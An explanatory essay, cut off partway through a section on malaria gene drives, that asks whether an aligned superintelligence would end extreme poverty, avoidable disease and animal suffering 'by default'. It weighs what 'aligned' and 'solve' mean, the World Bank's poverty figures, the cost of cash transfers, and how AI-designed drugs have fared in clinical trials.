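# Would aligned superintelligence end poverty, disease and animal suffering by default?

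## What does it mean for aligned AI to solve other problems "by default"?

Some people who work on AI risk believe that if somebody builds an AI far more capable than any human, and it does what it should, then poverty, disease and animal suffering will end as a consequence. On this view, work on any of those problems today matters far less than work on making AI go well.

The view circulates mostly in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out where money and working time do the most good, and who have long split their efforts between global health, animal welfare and dangers from new technology. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive "aligned with human values" should explain why they still spend time and money on issues that it will probably solve. One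 commenter replied that much of the movement already agrees: William MacAskill, one of its founders, had decided to focus only on advanced AI, and the organisation 80,000 Hours had made it the main focus. These decisions are weak support for the view, because a person can put AI first purely out of fear that it will kill everyone, and have no opinion on whether an aligned one would end malaria.

Defenders argue that intelligence is the scarce ingredient in almost every solution. How much they are claiming depends on what "aligned", "solve" and "by default" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

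### Aligned to what?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically every cognitive task a human can. Many writers discuss this question in terms of AGI, though the claim that aligned AI would solve other problems by default is strongest for superintelligence.

An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its makers meant it to have. The philosopher Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, treats alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. On this definition, a chess program that loses to mediocre opponents can still be aligned, because it is trying to win. An AI that behaves well only because people can force it to is controlled rather than aligned. An aligned AI can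 also do enormous harm if its designers want something harmful, so Dung separates alignment from the larger problem of making AI a force for good. Once people have solved the technical problem, they are still free to choose whose values the AI should serve.

A *principal* is a person, company or government whose instructions or values an AI serves. The term is broader than "designers" because, when companies sell AI, one firm trains a model, another builds a product on it, a customer types the request, and a government may have a say over all of them.

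Even once the principal is settled, an AI could be aligned to different things. It might follow a user's instructions, or satisfy the preferences people actually have, including unstated ones. It might act on human values, meaning the moral standards people hold even when they would rather not live up to them. Or it might act on idealised values, the ones people would hold if they knew more and had reflected for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, proposed a version of this last target in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition".

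Suppose a poultry company asks a superintelligent AI to make chicken cheaper. An AI aligned to instructions would do so, and it might breed birds that put on weight faster, pack more of them into each shed and speed up the slaughter line. It would not have deceived or disobeyed anyone. If its designers wanted an AI that follows instructions, it would be a complete success by Dung's definition.

An AI that served people's actual preferences would have to consider everyone with a stake in how the poultry company keeps its birds, not only the company. Some shoppers dislike the thought of crowded sheds but buy the cheapest packet anyway, and neighbours mind the smell. The AI would balance these people's preferences in some way, and it would give weight to the birds' welfare only as far as people care about it.

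Human values give an AI more reason to protect animals. Most people believe that cruelty to animals is wrong, and an AI that acted on this belief might refuse to breed the faster-growing bird even if the company and its customers were happy with it. But most people also believe that eating chicken is fine, so the same AI would presumably still help produce it.

Nobody knows what an AI would do with idealised values. People who fully understood the life of a broiler chicken might want the industry gone, and the AI might then work on growing meat from cells. Or they might still accept farming chickens that live well and die quickly, however long they reflected. Someone who is sure of the first outcome will readily believe that aligned AI would end factory farming, but that confidence rests mostly on a view about ethics rather than about AI.

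The choice of target also changes how much the claim asserts. Suppose "aligned" means acting on the values people would hold after ideal reflection, and suppose those values condemn needless suffering. Then it is close to true by definition that an aligned superintelligence with enough power ends whatever needless suffering it can. The difficulty is entirely in whether those conditions hold. On Dung's definition, engineers might plausibly achieve alignment, but it would not lead directly to the end of poverty, because that depends on what the principals want.

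It is easy to confuse the narrow and broad meanings of alignment, taking the odds of success from the first and the benefits from the second. Much practical alignment work aims to get a model to carry out a user's task helpfully and without causing harm. The forum writer assumed something broader, and a commenter under *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* asked, "Exactly who did you solve alignment for?" The writer replied that the goal should be alignment with all of humanity, but admitted to not being naive enough to take that for granted. Who AI is likely to be aligned with, and what each possibility would mean for the poor and for animals, needs a longer discussion.

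### Possible, affordable, done

"Solve" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that ending a problem is technically possible because a method exists, that it is affordable because those who would have to pay could do so without great sacrifice, or that someone has done it and the harm has stopped.

Extreme poverty shows that a problem can persist even when solving it looks possible and affordable. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026), by a working group convened by the Brookings Institution, estimates the cost of cash payments to poor households, which governments and charities can now send by mobile phone. In 23 countries that hold about half of the world's poor, roughly 170 billion dollars a year would reduce extreme poverty from 12 percent of the population to 1 percent. A worldwide programme would cost about 0.3 percent of global GDP. Faye runs GiveDirectly, a charity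 that makes such payments, and so is likely to favour them. The group also acknowledges that important effects, such as those on exchange rates, are untested at national scale, and it wants a trial at about a billion dollars a year to measure them. Still, even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be under 1 percent of world income.

The claim is therefore much stronger if "solve" means ending a problem rather than discovering how to end it. A superintelligence that only discovered how to end extreme poverty would add to the methods that people already leave unused. Defenders can reasonably reply that the world as a whole can afford to end extreme poverty but no single donor can, and that one could if the cost fell a hundredfold. A superintelligence might also carry out the solution itself. Both replies are about what happens after the discovery, so they need a different kind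 of evidence from evidence that AI is clever.

One commenter on the forum post sensibly pointed out that yields are low where farmers lack equipment, fertiliser and good seed, and that the splitting of land into small parcels is a matter for policy. A better seed variety does not help farmers who cannot get it. But the commenter's opening claim, that AGI will never be of use in agriculture, is too strong.

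"By default" then means without further effort aimed at the particular problem, given only that alignment succeeds. One could predict that after superintelligence, a health ministry that sets out to eliminate malaria will find the job far easier, or that malaria will disappear whether or not any ministry tries to eliminate it. The first prediction is plausible, but it is no reason to stop caring about malaria, since someone must still want it gone and be in a position to act. Only the second supports the conclusion that work on malaria matters little compared with work on AI.

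If one official typed "end malaria" and an AI did the rest, that would strictly be effort aimed at the problem, but so little that it would still be true in spirit that AI had solved the problem by default. The remaining question would be whether anyone with the power to give that instruction would give it.

People could stop farming animals without any new technology, but most don't want to. For wild animals, nobody has a method of reducing suffering that would work at any scale, so even a solution in the weakest sense would be new.

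### How large the problems are now

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. Its latest estimate, in the *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), is that 811 million people are extremely poor in 2026. That is one in ten, a rate unchanged since 2019. About two thirds of the extreme poor lived in sub-Saharan Africa in 2025, according to Kharas and colleagues. These numbers are uncertain. In September the World Bank (2026) cut its March estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million, to 824 million, mainly because of a new survey in South Asia. That revision was larger than the fall the Bank now estimates between 2024 and 2026.

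Around 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, and growth in East and South Asia accounts for most of the decline since then. China alone went from a billion extremely poor people to almost none by 2015. If neither AI nor anything else changes current trajectories, extreme poverty will barely change until 2030 and will probably rise by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. If every country could match South Korea's historical pace, the extreme poverty rate would be 1.2 percent by 2050.

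Average consumption worldwide rose from 13 to 22 dollars a day between 1990 and 2026, while that of the extreme poor rose only from 1.80 to 1.95, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. This often-cited gap is partly a result of how extreme poverty is defined. Anyone whose consumption rises above 3 dollars a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never rise far. The fall in that average over the past decade is more telling. The 3-dollar line is also very low, and most of the 3.7 billion people who live on less than 8.30 dollars a day would not say that poverty had ended just because everyone had passed it.

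For disease, the useful category is avoidable death. *Avoidable Mortality Among People with Disabilities in South Korea* sets out the criteria used by the OECD and Eurostat, which look at deaths before the age of 75. They class a death as preventable if public health measures could have prevented the illness or injury, and as treatable if timely and effective care could have saved the patient afterwards. Nobody has a proper worldwide count. According to the World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026*, about 61 million people died in 2023, and only about 12 million of those deaths have meaningful information on the cause. The closest thing to a total is an older, partial estimate. In 2018, Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that 8.6 million people in low- and middle-income countries had died in 2016 of conditions that good health care could have treated.

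In 2024 about 4.9 million children under five died, and nearly half of them, 2.3 million, were newborns. The WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) attributes most of these deaths to a lack of proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth. Sub-Saharan Africa had 58 percent of the deaths. Infectious diseases caused more than half of the deaths there, compared with 9 percent in Europe and Northern America.

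Malaria is a partial exception. It killed 610,000 people in 2024, slightly more than the year before. UN News (2025) reported these figures along with a warning that resistance to current medicines is spreading in Africa and that defeating the disease depends on drugs nobody has developed yet. An AI that was merely good at chemistry would help develop them.

Rich regions have avoidable deaths too. *Causes and extent of avoidable mortality across the european union* reports a 2022 rate of 241 per 100,000 people in the European Union, excluding COVID-19. The rate was 161 in Italy and 520 in Latvia, though doctors in the two countries can prescribe much the same drugs.

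The number of animals killed for food is far larger than any of these figures. People slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten are chickens. Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. In 2023 Alison Mood and colleagues estimated from the tonnage that between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. The range is wide largely because the average weight of a fish is uncertain.

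For wild animals, there are only rough estimates for individual groups. Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there were about 50 billion wild birds. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated 20 quadrillion ants in 2022, and Rosenberg and colleagues estimated around 10 quintillion soil arthropods, mostly mites and springtails, in 2023. How many of these animals can suffer is an open question, and the answer greatly affects the count, since including soil arthropods makes it some 200 million times larger than counting only birds.

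## Why might aligned superintelligence solve everything else?

The claim is almost as old as AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who repeat that phrase often omit Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

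The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge revived Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes control of events. He thought that without superhuman minds, new technology would pile up as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He therefore saw inventing technology and putting it to use as separate problems, and expected superhuman intelligence to help with both. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list post, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a web page that offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. He later decided that speed would be fatal unless somebody first worked out how to give the machine good goals, but he remained just as optimistic about what a machine with good goals could do.

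In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could solve almost any problem he could imagine, or at least help people solve it. He said that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would be capable of eliminating disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. Whether it would actually do so depended, in his view, on its makers giving it philanthropic goals, and he warned that they might build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

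In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that superintelligent AI might exist within a century, but denied that this would "obviate the need to address mundane matters" such as war, poverty and disease.

When Demis Hassabis was raising money in 2010 for DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, he told investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis explained that by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science and medicine, such as the nature of time. He now takes the phrase to cover much more, and people often quote it as a promise about all human problems.

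Cody Albert drew the practical conclusion in 2025, in the forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, which counts global health, pandemics and animal welfare among the "issues that will likely all be solved by AI". The post has little to say about why this is likely. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The problems are solvable in principle.
2. A superintelligence would find the solutions.
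3. The solutions would become cheap.
4. Whoever controls the superintelligence would want the problems solved, at least a little.
5. Nothing would block delivery.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a 33 percent chance. At 95 percent per premise, the conclusion's chance rises to 77 percent. Defenders can fairly say that the later premises become much more likely once the earlier ones hold, because a solution that costs almost nothing needs little goodwill and is hard to obstruct.

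The easiest premise to accept is that the problems are solvable in principle. Some countries have already ended extreme poverty, doctors in Italy prevent deaths that doctors in Latvia do not, and people could stop farming animals tomorrow. The suffering of wild animals is the only problem for which the premise depends on faith in methods that nobody has yet imagined.

### Would it find the solutions?

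The best evidence that AI can find solutions is that it has begun to solve problems that the best humans had failed to solve. During 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. In biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Hassabis says in McDowell's transcript that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 of these shapes, and that AlphaFold then predicted about 200 million. About three million researchers use it.

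These results make it hard to argue that discovery has a ceiling just above the level of a gifted human. They are weaker evidence about malaria or poverty, because they involved problems where success was easy to measure. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, a computer can often check it faster, and failed attempts harm nobody. AlphaFold had a clear measure of success and could learn from a large store of known protein structures that other people had spent half a century collecting.

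Hassabis recalls that DeepMind's first game-playing system had to learn Pong from only the pixels on the screen. For months it lost every match 21–0. Then it won a point, then several, and soon whole games. This kind of learning works only where thousands of failures are acceptable, so a health ministry can't use it to learn how to run its clinics.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. Extra pilots, for example, are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. In biology, cells take days or weeks to grow, and human trials often take years. In poor countries, corruption can slow progress, and people may distrust a treatment that works. For these reasons, Amodei is less confident that AI can bring about economic growth and reduce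 inequality than that it can invent fundamental technologies. He has a commercial reason to be optimistic, so his doubt deserves some weight.

But Amodei also gives a good reason to think that intelligence is often what is missing. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of that delay came from nobody having had the idea, rather than from slow experiments. Amodei expects other shortages to limit AI at first, but he thinks it will increasingly find ways around them, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. This is the basis of his forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

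Amodei is also describing something weaker than superintelligence, roughly a very large number of brilliant scientists working at high speed. A far more capable mind might need fewer experiments because it would learn more from each, but it would still need some. It couldn't work out by reasoning alone whether a vaccine protects children for ten years if the answer depends on facts about immune systems that nobody has measured. It would also need patients' consent, though it might produce a treatment so plainly effective that few people would refuse it.

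### How cheap could the solutions become?

In 2003, Bostrom gave the core of the argument that superintelligence would make it cheap to help everyone. If its benefits are vast, he wrote, people need not haggle over how to divide them, since "even a tiny share would be enough" to give anyone a very long and very good life.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates that cash payments could nearly end extreme poverty for roughly 0.3 percent of world GDP a year. If we round world output down to 100 trillion dollars a year, that is 300 billion dollars. If output grows tenfold and the payments still cost 300 billion, they will take 0.03 percent of it. After hundredfold growth, they will take 0.003 percent. In general, a programme that takes a share *c* of output today will take *c*/*g* when output has grown by a factor of *g*, and *c*/(*gk*)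 if AI also makes the programme *k* times cheaper.

A person who earns 50,000 dollars a year would pay 150 dollars, or 0.3 percent of their income, as a proportional share of the cost of ending extreme poverty. If their income grew tenfold, the same 150 dollars would be 0.03 percent. The people in charge of an economy that had grown this much would only have to care slightly more about ending extreme poverty than about the last 0.03 percent of their income.

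AI could also make the programme itself cheaper. Much of the present cost arises because governments don't know exactly who is poor, so they pay some people who are not and give others more than they need. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a later version of the same study, estimates that paying every poor household exactly what it lacks, and nobody else, would cost only 0.08 percent of world GDP. Nobody can do this now, but closing some of the gap requires gathering and interpreting information, which AI should be good at, provided that poor households are willing to share theirs.

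How soon any of this happens depends on growth. Output takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3 percent a year, but only nine years at 30 percent. Unless AI speeds up growth enormously, the cheapness argument applies to a future that most of today's poor will not live to see.

It also assumes that the poor will be no poorer than they are today. If AI took over the work by which people in poor countries earn a living, many more people would need help, and each would need more. In an extreme case, all 3.7 billion people who live on less than 8.30 dollars a day would lose their entire income, and somebody would have to pay each of them 3 dollars a day. That would cost about 4 trillion dollars a year, or rather less because a dollar buys more in poor countries. This is 4 percent of output today and would be 0.4 percent after tenfold growth. That is about the share of output it would take to end extreme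 poverty now, which the world has not been willing to pay. After hundredfold growth the share would be 0.04 percent, so a defender who expects growth that large can accept even this case.

The calculation applies poorly to farmed animals. Hardly anyone benefits from extreme poverty, so ending it mostly costs money, but factory farming gives billions of people cheap food they like. Growth would make it easier for them to pay for better treatment of animals, but also to buy more meat.

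### Would the people in control want it?

If solutions become that cheap, the people in control would need only a little goodwill to fund them. Most people would rather that children did not die of malaria, and would give up something trivial to prevent it.

AlphaFold is an encouraging example of what can happen when copies cost almost nothing. DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions in a public database when it could have kept them secret and sold access. It did so partly because scientists had built AlphaFold's training data and made it public, and partly because no single organisation could have followed up more than a fraction of the uses. Hassabis calls the decision obviously right, but thinks not every company would have made it. Although sharing was easy and brought DeepMind great prestige, the outcome still depended on the values of the few people who made the decision.

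Albert argued in a comment on the forum post that an AI aligned only to a small group might still satisfy many of everyone else's preferences. That is plausible when helping others doesn't require the group to give up anything it values, but less so when the group wants to stay in power and a healthier, richer, better educated population would threaten that. Amodei has also become more guarded, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them.

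### Would laws and lobbies survive?

Critics most often attack the last premise. One commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that to solve poverty and ill health "power needs to shift", and that science and technology do not seem able to fix power structures. On this view, landowners would still vote down a land reform even if a superintelligence had designed it perfectly.

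Defenders reasonably object that critics imagine superintelligence only as a way to speed up research, and assume the rest of society stays as it was in 2026. Italy and several American states, for example, have banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells. Many animal advocates expect the farm lobby to keep these bans in place even after AI solves the engineering problems. But lobbyists persuade, plan, draft laws and raise money, and a superintelligence would do all of these better than they do. It would also be better than the campaigners on the other side and the officials who weigh up the arguments. If machines also do the farming, it is unclear whose jobs the bans protect, or why a legislator would need the lobby's support. Even the owners of AI companies cannot be sure of keeping their gains, because property rights last only as long as someone enforces them.

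The speed of AI thinking makes it even harder to imagine today's politics lasting. AIs that thought a hundred times faster than people would do five centuries of thinking in five years. A forecaster in 1520 who tried to predict the politics of 2020 would have taken the power of guilds and bishops for granted. On this argument, either AI progress stalls well short of superintelligence or, realistically, nearly everything changes, so a superintelligent economy would not have to wait for a state to repeal its ban on cell-grown chicken.

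If nobody can foresee which institutions will exist after superintelligence, nobody can be sure that present obstacles will last. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that aligned AI will end poverty, because the things that now help the poor are also products of present politics. Health ministries, aid budgets, elections and laws against cruelty to animals might all disappear along with the farm lobby.

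A defender can reply that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. An amateur who plays the world chess champion cannot foresee the champion's moves, but can be quite sure of losing. Similarly, someone might have no idea how a superintelligence would end malaria and still be confident that it would.

The comparison with a chess champion is fair, but it assumes a known goal and a weaker opponent. Everyone knows the champion is trying to win, but nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence would try to close the poultry company's sheds or make its chicken cheaper. And if the farm lobby, its opponents and the government all have superintelligent help, the outcome is no longer obvious, and whoever starts with more money and computers may well win.

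Sweeping away today's laws can also conflict with being aligned. Amodei does not think that governments will hand over their economic policy to an AI, or that they should. Suppose a government keeps that control, wants to protect its farmers and has an AI that faithfully follows its instructions. The AI would uphold the ban on cell-grown meat, and would probably catch more smugglers than the police do now. If it overturned the ban against the government's wishes, it would not be aligned with the government. So superintelligence can remove a political obstacle only if its principals want the obstacle gone, or if its makers aligned it to something other than its principals' instructions.

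## Could it cure the remaining diseases, and would the cures arrive?

AI will probably help more with finding cures than with getting them to patients.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei made the best-known forecast about discovery, that powerful AI could fit up to a century of progress in biology into a decade or less. He called this the "compressed 21st century" and expected it to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic and mental illness, and a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Cancer deaths might fall by 95 percent or more, and people might live to 150. He offered these as guesses and allowed for exceptions. For example, some rare cancers might persist, and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

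Amodei has since made bolder predictions. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He made much the same promise in a video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). His 2024 essay explains his reasons better.

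### Which parts of biology speed up

Amodei thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, though famous scientists may also succeed repeatedly because they get the best laboratories and students. Many of the discoveries began as cheap side projects. Most don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on hundreds at once.

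Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot make bad data good. Amodei replies that he has in mind a virtual biologist, which would collect better data by planning experiments, directing laboratory robots or human staff, and inventing new measurement methods.

A superintelligence would still have to wait for experimental results. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend six on thinking and planning and four on waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that thought infinitely fast would cut the project to four years, a speed-up of only two and a half times. For a tenfold speed-up, it would also have to cut the waiting from four years to one, by running experiments side by side or needing fewer of them. Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments have to follow others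 and each takes a fixed time.

Human trials cause the longest delay. Amodei attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, and weak drugs do need larger trials. Under the usual assumptions, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs 25. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

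A large effect doesn't shorten every part of a trial, though. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, doctors must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Some benefits are also slow to appear. The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was so widespread that enough unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds might take many years to show a benefit. If one such trial took six years and failed, the next result would come after Amodei's decade had ended. His forecast is therefore more believable for infections than for diseases that develop slowly.

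Researchers could shorten these trials if they found a biomarker, an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the later illness. But David Shaywitz, who has worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck, warns that showing an early sign can be trusted takes a lot of work. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) explains that researchers generally need to observe both the sign and the eventual outcome, so someone has to wait for the outcome first. Old medical records and stored blood samples might spare an AI some of that wait.

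### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In its two main trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 percent on placebo. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics simulations and aimed at an already known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label.

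Rentosertib, a pill for scarring of the lungs, has a better claim to it, because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein that it blocks. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The final-stage trial, planned for 320 patients, began in September 2026, and its main results are due in October 2029. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that its makers improved with AI, is also in final-stage trials, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

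There is no agreed count of the rest. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in human trials in early 2026, but warns against treating it as authoritative. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that few have got far, even though investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. Several prominent candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, adds Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited benefit, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's results looked poor.

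Most drugs fail no matter who designs them, so success rates are more informative than single cases. Phase 1 trials test safety in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* discusses an analysis in which about 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, but only about 40 percent passed Phase 2, a normal rate for the industry. The sample was only about sixty molecules.

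Even the Phase 1 advantage may be small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical pass rate of 40 to 65 percent, but the FDA's figure is about 70 percent. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, found a rate of 75 percent for recent AI-assisted programmes at small drug companies. These programmes also tend to use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

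Phase 2 matters more than Phase 1. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3, so about 6 in 100 get through all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about 8 in 100 would get through. If it doubled the Phase 2 rate instead, nearly 13 in 100 would.

Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI hasn't improved Phase 2 results because biologists often choose the wrong target, even though AI has become good at making molecules that act on a chosen one. Shaywitz reports that she describes these molecules as keys for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs under development in 2024 involved only 37 targets. Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but only after people measure far more human biology. She doesn't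 think a sufficiently clever reader could find the cures in existing knowledge.

This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, since his virtual biologist would do the measuring. The trial results are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, and any drug now close to approval began with AI that is primitive by today's standards. But they do show that designing molecules faster hasn't made the rest of the process faster. IQVIA found that total development time had grown again, matching its longest of the past decade. Cancer drugs spend an average of 10.8 years in trials.

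A superintelligence could pick better targets, recruit patients sooner and stop hopeless trials early. If it also invented treatments with very large effects, it could plausibly produce cures for most infections and many genetic diseases within a decade. For diseases that take decades to develop, it would need more time or a good biomarker.

### Which diseases would get the attention?

Psoriasis, lung scarring and severe asthma affect many people in rich countries, whose insurers or governments will pay for treatment. Companies have little reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) predicts that AI drug development will focus on the same markets unless someone changes the incentives by funding the research directly or promising to buy the product.

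Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, says that neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12 percent of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1 percent of research spending. It takes the figure from its own earlier work, and 12 percent is probably too high for the diseases on the World Health Organization's list, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness. It would fit a wider group that includes malaria and tuberculosis, which are not on the list and cause far more illness than most diseases that are. The gap between burden and research spending would be large for the wider group, but if the listed diseases caused only 1 percent of the burden, a research share of just under 1 percent would be roughly proportionate.

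Cheap intelligence should narrow any such gap in the early stages of research. A charity that can't afford a team of chemists could ask an AI for a new malaria drug. But trials are the expensive part. Taking a cancer drug through them costs an average of about 670 million dollars, including the cost of failures, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Trials of drugs for infections may be much cheaper, but if AI makes drug design nearly free and trials stay expensive, whoever pays for trials will decide which diseases get cures.

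Companies may not want to pay for biomarkers either. Shaywitz cites the drug researcher Jack Scannell's point that a company can patent a molecule it invents and keep most of the profit, but a better way of predicting which drugs work also helps its competitors. Governments and charities may have to fund that work, for diseases of rich countries as well as poor ones.

### From an approved drug to a treated patient

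Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of reaching people, because doctors generally use a drug once it exists. That is a fair description of rich countries, but in poor countries most child deaths still result from a lack of measures that have existed for decades.

Price is often the first obstacle. A patent typically lets one company control sales for 20 years from the application date, and the most profitable price may exclude most patients, as it did at first with HIV drugs. AI could lower the cost of manufacture, but the company wouldn't have to pass on the savings. It might charge poor countries less, since a small profit there is better than none, provided that the cheap pills aren't resold in rich countries. AI could also design a different molecule that does the same job without infringing the patent, but someone would have to pay for new trials.

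Next, each country's regulator has to approve the drug. This mostly involves reading and judging evidence, so AI could greatly shorten it if officials are willing to rely on it. Supplying the drug is harder. AI can predict which clinics will run out and plan better delivery routes, but it can't keep a vaccine cold in a clinic without electricity. A superintelligence might do more good by inventing a vaccine that survives heat.

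AI is already useful for diagnosis. Rethink Priorities describes systems that look for tuberculosis in medical images, check eyes for disease and advise health workers who have no specialist nearby. A nurse with such a system may be able to do some of a specialist's work, but somebody still has to take the image, draw the blood and give the injection. Rethink Priorities doubts that AI will fully replace trained staff and working supply chains. Capable robots would weaken that objection, but clinics would have to buy and maintain them.

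Finally, the patient has to accept the treatment. Amodei worries that some people will refuse what AI offers, and he doesn't think it would be right to force them. He takes comfort in the fact that most people who complained about new technologies in the past ended up using them. AI could patiently answer a worried parent's questions in any language, but it could also write very convincing rumours.

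An invented example shows how much these obstacles can matter. Suppose 100 people have an infection, and an existing drug cures 90 percent of those who finish the course. Half of the 100 get a correct diagnosis, 70 percent of those find the drug in stock, and 80 percent of those finish it. The drug then cures 25 people. If AI invented a perfect drug, it would cure 28. If AI instead made diagnosis perfect, the old drug would cure 50. For diseases that doctors can already treat, a better drug may help less than improvements in diagnosis, supply or adherence, unless it is also much easier to deliver.

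### Cures that need less delivery

A daily pill is among the hardest treatments to deliver. A million patients need 365 million pills a year, and each patient needs a diagnosis and a reliable supply, and has to keep taking the pills after feeling better.

A vaccine needs no diagnosis, and one that works after a single dose needs only one visit. The first two malaria vaccines the WHO recommended need four doses each. If nine in ten children turn up for the first dose, and nine in ten of those return for each later one, only 66 percent will get all four. Amodei points out that existing malaria treatment has to be repeated each time a person catches the disease, and he wrote in 2024 that researchers were already working on single-dose vaccines. Even a single-dose vaccine would have to reach each year's newborns for as long as the disease survived.

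Gene drives might avoid the need to reach patients. Normally, a mosquito that carries a gene on one of its two matching chromosomes passes it to half of its young. A gene drive includes the instructions for CRISPR, which cuts the other chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so nearly all the young inherit it. A drive can therefore spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying malaria, or even one that leaves the females infertile.

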